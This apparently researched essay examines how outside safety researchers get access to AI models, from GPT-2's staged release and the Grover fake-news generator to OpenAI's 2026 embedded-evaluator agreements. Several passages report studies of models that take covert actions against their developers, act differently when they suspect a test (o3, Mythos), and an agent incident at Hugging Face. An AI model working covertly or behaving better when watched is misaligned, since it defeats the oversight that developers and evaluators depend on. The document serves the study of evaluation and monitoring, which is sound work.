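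Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking to the press and said they had worked within their mandates while the company was still writing its rules for such investigations. They feared that former colleagues would now be afraid to talk to outsiders. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed evaluators, avoid changes that make its models' reasoning harder to monitor, and tell employees clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

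Outsiders can't easily judge the dismissals, since the letter gives one side's account and OpenAI has an interest in protecting its secrets and its reputation. But the third recommendation makes sense regardless of who was right. Evaluators often learn what to look for from employees, and employees who don't know which conversations could get them dismissed will talk to evaluators less.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have delivered

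OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out the terms.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Transluce, a non-profit, has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests. Goodfire, which specialises in what happens inside neural networks, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and correct problems.

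Under these agreements, evaluators can get much more than an API account, including unreleased models, copies saved during training, training data and monitoring records. These cover the bottom row of the table and several other rows. Apollo Research may publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

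They still fall short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal message system. They can speak freely only to staff the company has approved, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Korbak called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

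Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so, which is a real concession because readers will at least know that something is missing. Transluce won't be able to publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, a serious gap when companies rely so much on them. Mowshowitz noted that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

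Other parts are still only plans. OpenAI and METR have yet to agree on the scope of a second, broader assessment, and Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027. In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. That month the leading American companies also promised President Trump to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but the agreement is voluntary and did not specify how the reviews should work.

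### Who chooses the examiners

In all these arrangements, the developer chooses who examines it. Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group, says outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims and supplement its expertise "where appropriate". The company decides when an assessment is appropriate. An examiner who wants to be invited back therefore has a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody pressures them.

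The Hugging Face investigation provides the best evidence that this happens, because the investigators reported it. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they also said that when they drafted, edited and removed material, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting them or other outsiders after future incidents.

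Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the evaluation organisations, doubts that the proposed rules would prevent this. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argued that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum share funders and staff with one another and with the AI industry. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the Forum's December 2025 standard for independent testing and found that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It also found that the standard can't deal with a company's power to grant or refuse future access. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

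Shared funders don't show that any particular finding is wrong, and a small field will have few qualified people who have never worked with one another. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer, because rules about ownership and past jobs can't remove the incentive created when the company decides whom to invite next. A neutral board like the one proposed in 2021 could weaken that incentive, since evaluators would have to impress the board rather than the company. A law requiring access could also weaken it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI still chose who got access to their models.

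Academics without connections have gained the least. OpenAI mentioned four outside research groups in its August 2019 follow-up on GPT-2, and announced four outside evaluators in November 2026. The newer group can see far more, but all four are specialist organisations. A university researcher with an unusual idea still has to test public models, under rules that may forbid the test, or persuade one of the chosen organisations to take up the question. The critics of 2019 wanted many people to try different things, and a few teams working to an agreed scope can't replace that.

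The developer or a government can also withdraw access. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to Mythos 5.1, and all of Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when the company suspended them in June. Researchers may therefore lose access to a model halfway through a year-long study. Those who have downloaded a model's weights don't face this problem.

Vetted access is safer than publication. A few known people whose work the company can record are much less likely to misuse a model than an anonymous public is, and the company can revoke the access of anyone who does. They can also do a great deal of research without holding a copy of the weights that someone might steal. The protection isn't complete, since Anthropic thought a determined and well-funded state could have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's unguarded biological abilities, for instance by stealing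 the weights from the company. But letting six people from Apollo study a model on OpenAI's computers adds little to that danger, whereas a state could simply download published weights.

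## What the nine months of GPT-2's staged release showed

When OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 in February 2019, the company and its critics made predictions that people could check by the end of the year. Critics expected other groups to copy the model within a month or two, and thought defences would suffer because outsiders could not study it. OpenAI hoped to slow the copying and to learn enough from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones. It published four sizes of the model over almost nine months, and other groups published comparable models before it had finished.

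| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI published | What others published |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | The model with 124 million parameters | |
| May | The 355-million model, text written by all four sizes, and a simple detector | Grover's training code, its smaller generators, and its detectors in every size |
| 20 August | The 774-million model, a report, and a template agreement for sharing models | |
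| 22 August | | OpenGPT-2, a copy of the full model, from students at Brown University |
| September | | CTRL, a 1.6-billion model from Salesforce, and the largest Grover generator |
| 5 November | The full 1.5-billion model, a better detector, and an updated report | |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

### How convincing the text was

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In an early experiment, three sizes of the model each continued a real *New York Times* article 20 times, and readers saw only the three or four most readable continuations. Solaiman and colleagues report that readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66 per cent of the time. The two larger models scored around 75 per cent, statistically similar to the real articles. In August, OpenAI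 had reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers believed GPT-2's stories and 83 per cent believed the newspaper's.

Picking the best stories overstates how well the model usually writes, but a propagandist would pick them too. Kreps and McCain then ran a second experiment without this selection, which is closer to how a spammer would work. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar clutter. For each model, 200 people read one story apiece and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of ten, which was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model.

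The difference in credibility between the two largest models was not statistically significant. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to publish the full model, since the 774-million-parameter model was already public and the extra credibility seemed small. That is a sensible use of the result, although all the stories began from the first sentence of a single article, about a seized North Korean cargo ship. The experiment also included no score for a genuine article, so it doesn't show how close any of the models came to real journalism.

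In the comments, one reader noticed that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected "fake news", but none wrote that a machine might be the author. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story as a whole seemed plausible. OpenAI said in November that it hoped the delay had helped the public learn to be a little more suspicious of what they read. Kreps and McCain's readers showed little sign of that suspicion, although the report is from October, after eight months of publicity about GPT-2. This also counts against Hugh Zhang's argument that deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it, unless these readers had never heard of GPT-2.

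### How well detectors worked

The detector OpenAI published in May classified text by the words and pairs of words it contained. It was 88 per cent accurate on text from the smallest model and 74 per cent accurate on text from the largest. Guessing would have been 50 per cent accurate. The detector's accuracy rose to 97 and 93 per cent when GPT-2 chose each word from only the 40 most likely. In November OpenAI added a detector based on RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text but does not write it. The new detector recognised the full model's text with about 95 per cent accuracy.

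OpenAI thought a website would need a detector that was at least 99.9 per cent accurate. Suppose a program wrote 10,000 of the million articles on a site. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine writing would catch 9,500 of the program's articles, but it would also wrongly flag 49,500 human-written ones, so about five in six of the flagged articles would be human-written. At 99.9 per cent, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990, or about one in eleven of those flagged.

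An attacker can also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and left the detector unchanged, accuracy fell to 76 per cent. The RoBERTa detector also needed about 70 words of text to pass 90 per cent accuracy. OpenAI therefore wanted websites to use other evidence as well, such as how fast an account posts and how many accounts share an internet address. Delip Rao had made a similar point about spam filters in February.

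Solaiman and colleagues also found that a detector built for the small model worked poorly on the large one, while a detector trained on the large model's text worked well on the small model's. Outsiders could not have tested this in February. The critics were therefore right that researchers who had only the small model would build weaker defences. But those researchers needed the large model's text, not its weights, and OpenAI published a collection of that text in May.

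Detection also depended on how the model chose its words. Text produced by nucleus sampling was the hardest to recognise. In this method, the program picks from the smallest group of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, so it has more options when the next word is uncertain. A detector trained on such text also worked on text from the other methods. The University of Washington group had been right to ask OpenAI for control over word choice, although OpenAI could have met much of that need by generating varied samples itself.

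### Signs of misuse

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few explicit plans, but nobody sharing malicious code. The discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought the press coverage in February had prompted them. If so, the alarm had attracted the attention of some people OpenAI was worried about, though they seemed to know too little about machine learning to do much.

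In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it said that it could not easily monitor governments or sophisticated criminals, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. It did conclude that less skilled attackers, whom staged release was mainly supposed to delay, were a less immediate threat than it had thought.

### What the four partners could do

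Besides Cornell, OpenAI had three research partners. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined extremists' use of the model, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. Some partners received the model itself, and some received a secure page for generating text with it.

The agreement that Solaiman and colleagues published gave OpenAI substantial control. Partners had to report on their research every four weeks and show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. They needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. Partners had unlimited liability, while OpenAI's was tightly limited. The safety restriction meant OpenAI couldn't block a paper merely because it disliked the results, but almost any important result in misuse research concerns safety.

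Middlebury researchers used this access to fine-tune GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They prompted each version with "The greatest danger facing the world today is" and compared the vocabulary and topics of the outputs. Each version quickly reproduced the language of its sources, but not always their opinions. The white supremacist version, for example, produced several lines attacking Christianity before returning to Islam.

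The researchers then ran the text through Grover's public detector, which missed most of it. But in this small sample, the detector almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. Middlebury concluded that if such a detector flags even one or two per cent of a group's posts, investigators have reason to suspect the group of using a language model. This avoids false accusations because investigators judge the group by many posts rather than judging each post alone.

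OpenAI's November report included papers from two of its four research partners, Cornell and Middlebury, but none from Oregon or Texas. Four partnerships were few given how many people wanted to study the model, and each took long negotiations. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models, as some genetic databases do, but warned that every additional partner made a leak more likely.

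The Washington group gave far more people access to Grover than OpenAI gave to GPT-2, though OpenAI's process was safer. Lead author Rowan Zellers wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that the group had given the weights of its largest model to more than 30 research teams. Zellers, the Rowan whom Shevlane interviewed, checked applicants mainly by Googling their names. He admitted in the article that the process was far from ideal and that his group had made up the rules by itself.

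### Who copied GPT-2, and why

In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI* (2019), in the newsletter The Batch, some of these groups were also releasing their models in stages. The critics were therefore right that others could copy the model quickly. Zellers's group, for example, started Grover in April and finished it in late May. But the critics were wrong to assume that whoever copied the model would publish the result straight away.

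Some groups held back even though they doubted the danger. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people exaggerated the risk of fake news, but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Hugging Face announced in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair to OpenAI, from which the company had borrowed so much. Much of the delay therefore came from other groups' restraint rather than the difficulty of training the model.

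Connor Leahy, the German undergraduate who changed his mind about publishing, made the least successful copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated spending about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money on it. Google supplied computing time that he valued at around $43,000. His model was much worse than the full GPT-2, which Zellers thought was mainly because Leahy had trained it on too little text. Withholding such a weak model kept very little from attackers, though Leahy's decision mattered as a gesture.

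Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released their copy of GPT-2 two days after OpenAI had written that no full-size model was public. On standard tests, it generally scored between OpenAI's two largest models. Their post with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2: We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too* (2019), pointed out that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate.

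The subtitle's "you can too" was a little optimistic, since Google had given the students computing time worth $500,000. One reader asked whether it applied only to people with that much to spare. Gokaslan told Shevlane that they had wasted most of the computing time, because they trained ten versions and the first was the best. He thought a patient person could replicate GPT-2 for less than $10,000 in a little over a month. The students also had to rebuild GPT-2's training data, and their dataset stayed in use longer than their model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reported that people were still downloading the dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

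Salesforce's CTRL followed in September. Users could control the style of its text by putting a code before their request, for example to make it read like a post on Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. Critics had argued that GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be much use to propagandists, and both CTRL and Grover were easier to steer. The Salesforce researchers discussed their plans with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and other groups, but did not contact OpenAI's policy team.

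Shevlane found that OpenAI's refusals helped prompt some of these models. The Washington group built Grover after OpenAI's terms ruled out its research. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get access, and they wanted other researchers to have an open version to compare new models with. Leahy, by contrast, thought a big organisation was hoarding information, and the mystery around GPT-2 made copying it more exciting.

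Google had commercial reasons to help. All these projects used its cloud computing service, which runs on chips that Google designs, and a researcher who starts with code written for those chips will probably keep using them. Gokaslan said that GPT-2 was good marketing for the chips, but that Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly because it did not want headlines about giving away dangerous computing power. OpenAI had hoped that the price of training would limit who could copy GPT-2, but Google gave Leahy and the students free computing, without which they would have had a much harder time.

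Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success, because an attacker could not have downloaded a comparable model for about four to seven months, depending on what counts as comparable. In the early summer, Zellers was giving Grover to researchers who emailed him. Anyone could download the Brown model after six months, and CTRL came out after seven.

### What Grover proved about access

Grover is the critics' best example of research that withholding a model had prevented. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) describe how they built Grover, a program that writes fake news, and then turned it into a detector.

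Zellers and his colleagues first collected 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news websites. They then trained a model with the same network design as GPT-2. The largest version was the same size as the full GPT-2 and took two weeks to train. Zellers later put the cost at $35,000.

Unlike GPT-2, Grover learned from an article's website, date, authors and headline as well as its text. During training, the group randomly divided these parts into two sets and made the model predict one set from the other, so it could later fill in whichever parts were missing. Someone could enter the *New York Times*' web address and a headline linking vaccines to autism, and Grover would write an article in the paper's style. It could then make up an author's name and write a better headline.

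The group asked paid raters to judge how convincing the articles were, using 100 articles of each kind and three raters for each article. The raters scored Grover's ordinary news below human journalists' work, but they found its propaganda more trustworthy than articles from real propaganda sites, with an average score of 2.42 out of 3 against 2.19.

The group then built the detector from Grover itself, since a network that has learned to predict news articles has also learned a lot about what they normally look like. The group added a marker at the end of each article and a small extra layer that used the network's internal activity at that point to classify the text as written by a person or a machine. They trained the detector on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. To make the test more realistic, they started from an earlier saved copy of the network than the one that wrote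 the fakes.

The largest Grover detector identified Grover's own articles with 92 per cent accuracy. The best of the other detectors, which included versions of GPT-2 and Google's BERT, reached 73 per cent. Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself, and that researchers should therefore publish strong generators.

The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The largest rival had 355 million parameters, less than a quarter of Grover's 1.5 billion, and Grover had also trained on far more news. Its advantage may have come partly from size and training data, not only from having generated the articles. OpenAI's results with RoBERTa also cast doubt on the conclusion. RoBERTa can't write articles, but it recognised GPT-2's text better than a version of GPT-2 of the same size did.

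Grover shows that outsiders could do valuable work quickly once they had a large model. In two months, one university group produced a more controllable generator, a test of its effect on readers and a strong detector. This work may not have required anyone to publish a model's weights, since OpenAI could have let the group run its experiments privately. If it had, a generator designed specifically for fake news might never have existed.

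It is also unclear how much the detector protected anyone. Zellers wrote that Grover recognised 96 per cent of GPT-2's news articles without any extra training. But Middlebury found that Grover missed most text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, which an attacker would probably use. Even 96 per cent is well below the accuracy OpenAI thought websites needed.

Withholding GPT-2 both hindered and encouraged this research. Zellers and colleagues thanked OpenAI for drawing attention to machine-written disinformation through its staged release. They built Grover partly because OpenAI had made the subject seem urgent and partly because it had refused them what they needed to study it.

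### How much time the price of training bought

GPT-2 became so cheap to copy that its staged release can look pointless in hindsight. Salesforce's researchers estimated in 2019 that the model had cost $250,000 to train. Five years later, Willison wrote that a "GPT-2 class" model cost around $20, which suggests that the price fell 12,500-fold.

They describe different models, however. The $20 run, which took the programmer Andrej Karpathy 90 minutes, produced the smallest GPT-2 (Willison, 2024), which OpenAI had never withheld. The full model has about twelve times as many parameters, so training it on the same amount of text takes roughly twelve times as much computing and would cost about $240.

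The 2019 figure is probably too high as well. Shevlane estimates that the computing cost between $25,000 and $50,000, which fits what Zellers paid for Grover. In a June 2024 retrospective, Clark, who had led OpenAI's policy team, used figures of $50,000 for 2019 and $250 for 2024, a 200-fold fall in five years. If the price fell steadily, it halved about every eight months, and training that cost $50,000 in February 2019 would still have cost about $23,000 in November.

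Cheaper computing therefore did little to end the delay. A spammer who could not afford to train GPT-2 in February probably could not afford it in November either. That spammer got the model because someone else had trained it and put the weights online. If everyone had kept their copies private, the cost of training might have protected the public from poorly funded attackers for another two or three years.

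Clark concluded that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. This is a good objection to any plan to withhold a model of fixed ability permanently, but OpenAI had claimed only that it could gain some time.

### What Clark thought OpenAI got wrong

Clark wrote that every misuse OpenAI had listed did eventually happen, but mostly with much better systems released far later. The effects also seemed smaller than OpenAI had feared, at least by 2024. The most disruptive use of language models had probably been one OpenAI had not listed, filling the internet with poor writing to make money.

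Clark thought OpenAI had made this mistake by asking what an evil version of itself, rich and technically skilled, would do with GPT-2, when few such organisations exist. Misuse became common only when products like ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. OpenAI had noticed this possibility in 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues warned that a simple public tool for producing text in bulk could enable unskilled attackers. They added that it was hard to predict when such a tool would appear.

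Clark also accepted the complaint that OpenAI had raised the alarm without enough evidence. For example, it had warned that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others online, but had done no experiment to support this. He thought the research on fake news articles had been more helpful because it gave people some facts to argue about. Most of that research came after the February announcement.

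Clark suspected that withholding GPT-2 had backfired, because people copied it partly to prove OpenAI wrong. He thought there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published the model. That is probably true, and it fits what Leahy and the Brown students told Shevlane. But attackers would not have had less access, because they could have downloaded the original on the first day instead of waiting about six months for the Brown version. The backlash did more lasting damage if it led researchers to build models like Grover that were better suited to propaganda than GPT-2 was.

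### What would have happened without the delay

Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The lack of visible misuse before November fits both the critics' view that GPT-2 was harmless and OpenAI's view that withholding the larger models kept them from people who would have misused them.

Events after publication are better evidence. From late August anyone could download a model about as good as the full GPT-2, and from November the original. If GPT-2 had been very dangerous, people should have started doing serious harm with it then. Clark, who had more reason than most to defend the decision, says that the harms mostly came with later systems. So there was probably little harm for the delay to prevent.

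Nine months of preparation could explain why publication went smoothly, as a defender might argue, but only if somebody had prepared. OpenAI's reports describe a lot of research and many conversations with companies that disinformation might target, but they mention no website that installed a new defence in that time. Kreps and McCain's readers had not become noticeably warier of machines either. Researchers had made the most progress, but their detectors were still not accurate enough to use alone.

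The delay also seems to have done only modest harm. Some researchers spent months rebuilding a model that already existed, and many others waited. But people were already using the smaller versions to complete computer code, correct grammar and write poetry, and outsiders published several studies of detection before the full model came out. Nobody knows how many more studies there would have been if every researcher had had the full model from the start, or how many fewer if OpenAI had not made the subject famous.

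OpenAI could have made its experiment more informative by saying in advance what would change its plans. In August it wrote that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model or a partner's findings might alter its plan to publish the full model, but it didn't specify how much misuse or what kind of finding. By November larger models were already public, and Cameron, the senior member of OpenAI, admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release the full model. By then OpenAI would have gained little by withholding it, whatever its partners had found.

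## How much outside safety research depends on access to the newest models

One group built Grover because it had been refused a model. In 2022, three bigger projects trained large language models and released the weights so that other researchers could avoid the same problem.

### Models built for other people to study

EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to make a public copy of GPT-3. Most were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write in *EleutherAI* that the early members wanted to support open research and prevent the dangers of keeping such models private. In February 2022 the group released GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, was one of its authors.

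In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) said they released the model mainly to help safety research. They argued that many of the most interesting abilities appear only above a certain size and so can't be studied in smaller models. They especially wanted to help mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour, partly in the hope of noticing deception before it does harm. They also published copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps during its 150,000 steps of training so that researchers could watch its abilities develop, which was impossible through GPT-3's API.

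Black and colleagues also answered the argument about misuse by pointing out that labs kept using the models they withheld, so in effect the labs were claiming only that other people should not use them. They thought that governments and companies rich enough to train a large model were far more likely to do large-scale harm with one than a random individual was. This overlooks the poorer attackers whom withholding is most likely to delay. They had a better reply to the worry that the release would speed up AI development, which was that the leading labs already had stronger models and would learn little from this one. But that reply works only for a model that is behind the best, and they wrote that their case depended on the circumstances of this particular release.

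Meta published a family of models called OPT in May 2022. The largest was meant to match GPT-3 and had the same number of parameters, 175 billion. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained that restricted access had held back work on robustness, bias and toxicity, and argued that the whole research community should decide what counts as harm. The mathematician Giansiracusa (2022), in *In the Name of Openness*, called GPT-3 "application open but research closed", because paying customers had only black-box access. Anyone could download most of the OPT models. For the largest, Meta vetted requests and gave the weights themselves only to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. It barred commercial use of that model so that people would measure its faults before building products on it.

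The third model, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters and came from BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,200 people whose computing time was paid for by a French public grant. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, were more concerned with who gets to take part than with catastrophe. They wrote that the cost of training had excluded most researchers and that, as a result, most large models had been trained mainly on English. BLOOM was trained on 46 human languages. Phang and colleagues remarked that BigScience had paid little or no attention to technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. People often mention the three releases together, but only EleutherAI's was justified by the kind of safety research that critics of withholding now usually have in mind.

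A team led by Kevin Meng used GPT-NeoX-20B to show that it could rewrite thousands of facts stored in a model's weights at once. A team at the University of Maryland used OPT models to test a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets people recognise machine-written text. Meng's team had to change the weights, and the Maryland team had to control how the model chose its words. OpenAI had refused the Washington group this kind of access in 2019. Neither team needed the most capable model of its day.

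Black and colleagues at EleutherAI hoped that experiments on GPT-NeoX-20B might produce results that generalised to later systems, though they wrote that it was not itself the system anyone needed to make safe. How much safety research loses when a company withholds its newest model depends largely on how often results from older models generalise to newer ones, and on how many questions researchers can study only with the new model.

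### What different kinds of research need

Some research requires retraining a model but can be done with almost any model. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, described an Anthropic study of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one. This simulates a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered, where 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached 0.23. AI agents running Claude then scored higher.

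Anthropic used two small Chinese open-weight models from the Qwen family, with about 4 billion and half a billion parameters, although it could have used its own best models as the strong pupil. Outsiders who study small public models are therefore not necessarily doing so because they lack access to frontier ones.

Other questions are about one model's internal activity, and studying a substitute cannot answer them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether Claude Mythos Preview could tell when somebody was testing it. Anthropic compared the network's activity on contrasting sets of prompts to find patterns linked to suspicion of a test, then looked for those patterns during tests. It found unspoken signs of suspicion at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model's written reasoning mentioned suspicion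 at a rate of only 0.8 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed such patterns, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. An outsider with an ordinary account could have read Mythos's answers but could not have examined its internal activity.

Researchers can run large-scale tests through an API without a model's weights, though they may need more than the text of its answers. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) put thousands of questions to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and a Google Gemini model, and recorded the probability each model gave to its possible answers. They had to leave out the whole Claude and GPT-5 families because those APIs do not report probabilities. Researchers therefore could not use this method on some of the most important models, even though the companies had not withheld those models from anyone.

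Some safety research requires field data, meaning records of how people and companies use a model. To investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's logs of what its agents had done. Publishing the weights would not have helped, because weights contain no record of a model's past actions. Outsiders who research incidents therefore depend on the developer even when the model is public.

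Much safety research doesn't require access to a model. Charnock and colleagues, for example, read published evaluation reports, standards and earlier research, and talked to experts, to sort evaluators' access into three levels, ranging from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They then suggested which level would meet each standard in the European Union's code of practice. Restricting a model does not slow this kind of work and may increase demand for it.

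The critics' complaint is strongest for research on a particular model's inner workings or on what the model does when people use it, and much weaker for research on general methods, which can start on a public model and move to a better one later.

### From the 2024 argument about audits to today

The best-known argument for deeper access comes from a January 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues on audits, which are structured evaluations to identify a system's risks. They argued that auditors with only black-box access, who can send inputs and see outputs but can't look inside the system, will miss too much. A language model can receive far more inputs than anybody could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They also can't tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a separate filter in front of it.

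Zhang and colleagues at Meta had already encountered the problem of hidden filters when they compared the company's OPT model with GPT-3. Given a few examples to learn from, OPT was much better at deciding whether statements were racist or sexist, scoring 0.76 against GPT-3's 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the researchers had used GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which they suspected might include safety controls that the original model lacked. Because they could not check this, they did not know how much of the difference was due to the models themselves.

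*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box tests because they show how a system will behave in use, work whatever the system's design, and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues wrote, since the minimum may not be enough. A company that withholds a model and offers no access at all fails to meet even this weaker standard.

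The case for deeper access has since become stronger, because models have got better at detecting tests. In one experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of a model called o3. With its reasoning unedited, the model took covert actions, secretly working against what it was supposed to do, 13.2 per cent of the time. Removing passages that identified the situation as a possible test raised the rate to 24.2 per cent. In a second comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. A black-box tester who recorded only the first figure would have underestimated the problem by almost half.

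Apollo Research earns its income from evaluations and would benefit from deeper access, and the figures come from one model in one set of tests. Still, the experiment is hard to dismiss. The team changed only what the model had written about being tested, and its behaviour changed too, a finding that extra prompts could not have produced without that edit.

The case for giving outside researchers access to leading models has strengthened faster than their access has improved. In 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading model that had used more than black-box access and limited documents. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and helps the evaluators publish after reviewing their work for confidentiality and accuracy. By January 2026, some evaluators could also read a model's reasoning and spend longer on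 tests, but Charnock and colleagues found that most still had days rather than weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) called access to model internals, training data and companies' own test results "highly limited". The four agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 gave more access than any of these papers describe, but only to four organisations.

Companies' main objection is that an evaluator who can see inside a model might leak it, and engineers have been working on this problem. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells secure computing, described a design it worked on with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. The model runs inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that hides its contents from everything outside. The evaluator can record and steer the network's activity, but can take away only the results of computations that both sides agreed to beforehand. Charnock and colleagues,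 one of whom works at Pour Demain, caution that such tools must become more efficient on very large computations, and that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once. If these problems can be solved, developers will find it harder to say that they must choose between protecting a model's weights and letting people study them.

### What outside researchers use, and what stops them

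All 87 fellows of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, contributed to a poster session at its symposium on 28 March 2026. One observer estimated that about two-thirds of the posters used a Chinese open-weight model. That is a high share, given that the fellows worked on governance and security as well as alignment (MATS, 2026) and some of those projects presumably needed no model.

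That estimate shows that young researchers can do a lot without permission from an American company, but not which models they would have chosen if they'd had access to the internals of Claude or GPT. One of the featured talks was about uncovering misaligned models by retraining a small number of their parameters, which nobody can do through an ordinary chat window. The fellows may have picked Qwen because it was good enough, or because it was the best model whose internals they could access. A proper count could start from the posters MATS has put online, but someone would have to ask the fellows about their reasons.

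Good open-weight models have made it easier for outside researchers to work without the newest models. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, from an event run by the research group FAR.AI, called them a "big benefit" for independent researchers and noted that they easily beat the best models of a year or two before. Researchers who need a model that can plan, write code and use tools can therefore use an open-weight one. How much they lose by not having the newest model depends on how much models have changed in the months or years between the two.

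Many researchers also lack the money to make full use of their access. EleutherAI could send prompts to GPT-3 as a customer, but for financial reasons it ran only the cheapest version of its tests, with no worked examples in the prompt. It released GPT-NeoX-20B for free but warned that users would need two high-end graphics cards or one professional card just to run it, and considerably more to retrain it. Black and colleagues concluded that wide access to models requires wide access to computing. Even Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, used Meta's own 70-billion-parameter models on third-party servers because they were short of computing power.

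Outside safety research is also short of people. EleutherAI relied on volunteers, and Phang and colleagues admit that members would join a project enthusiastically and then drift away or deliver late. Access to a newer model would not have solved that. For groups like this, a grant might do more for safety research than model weights they can't afford to run.

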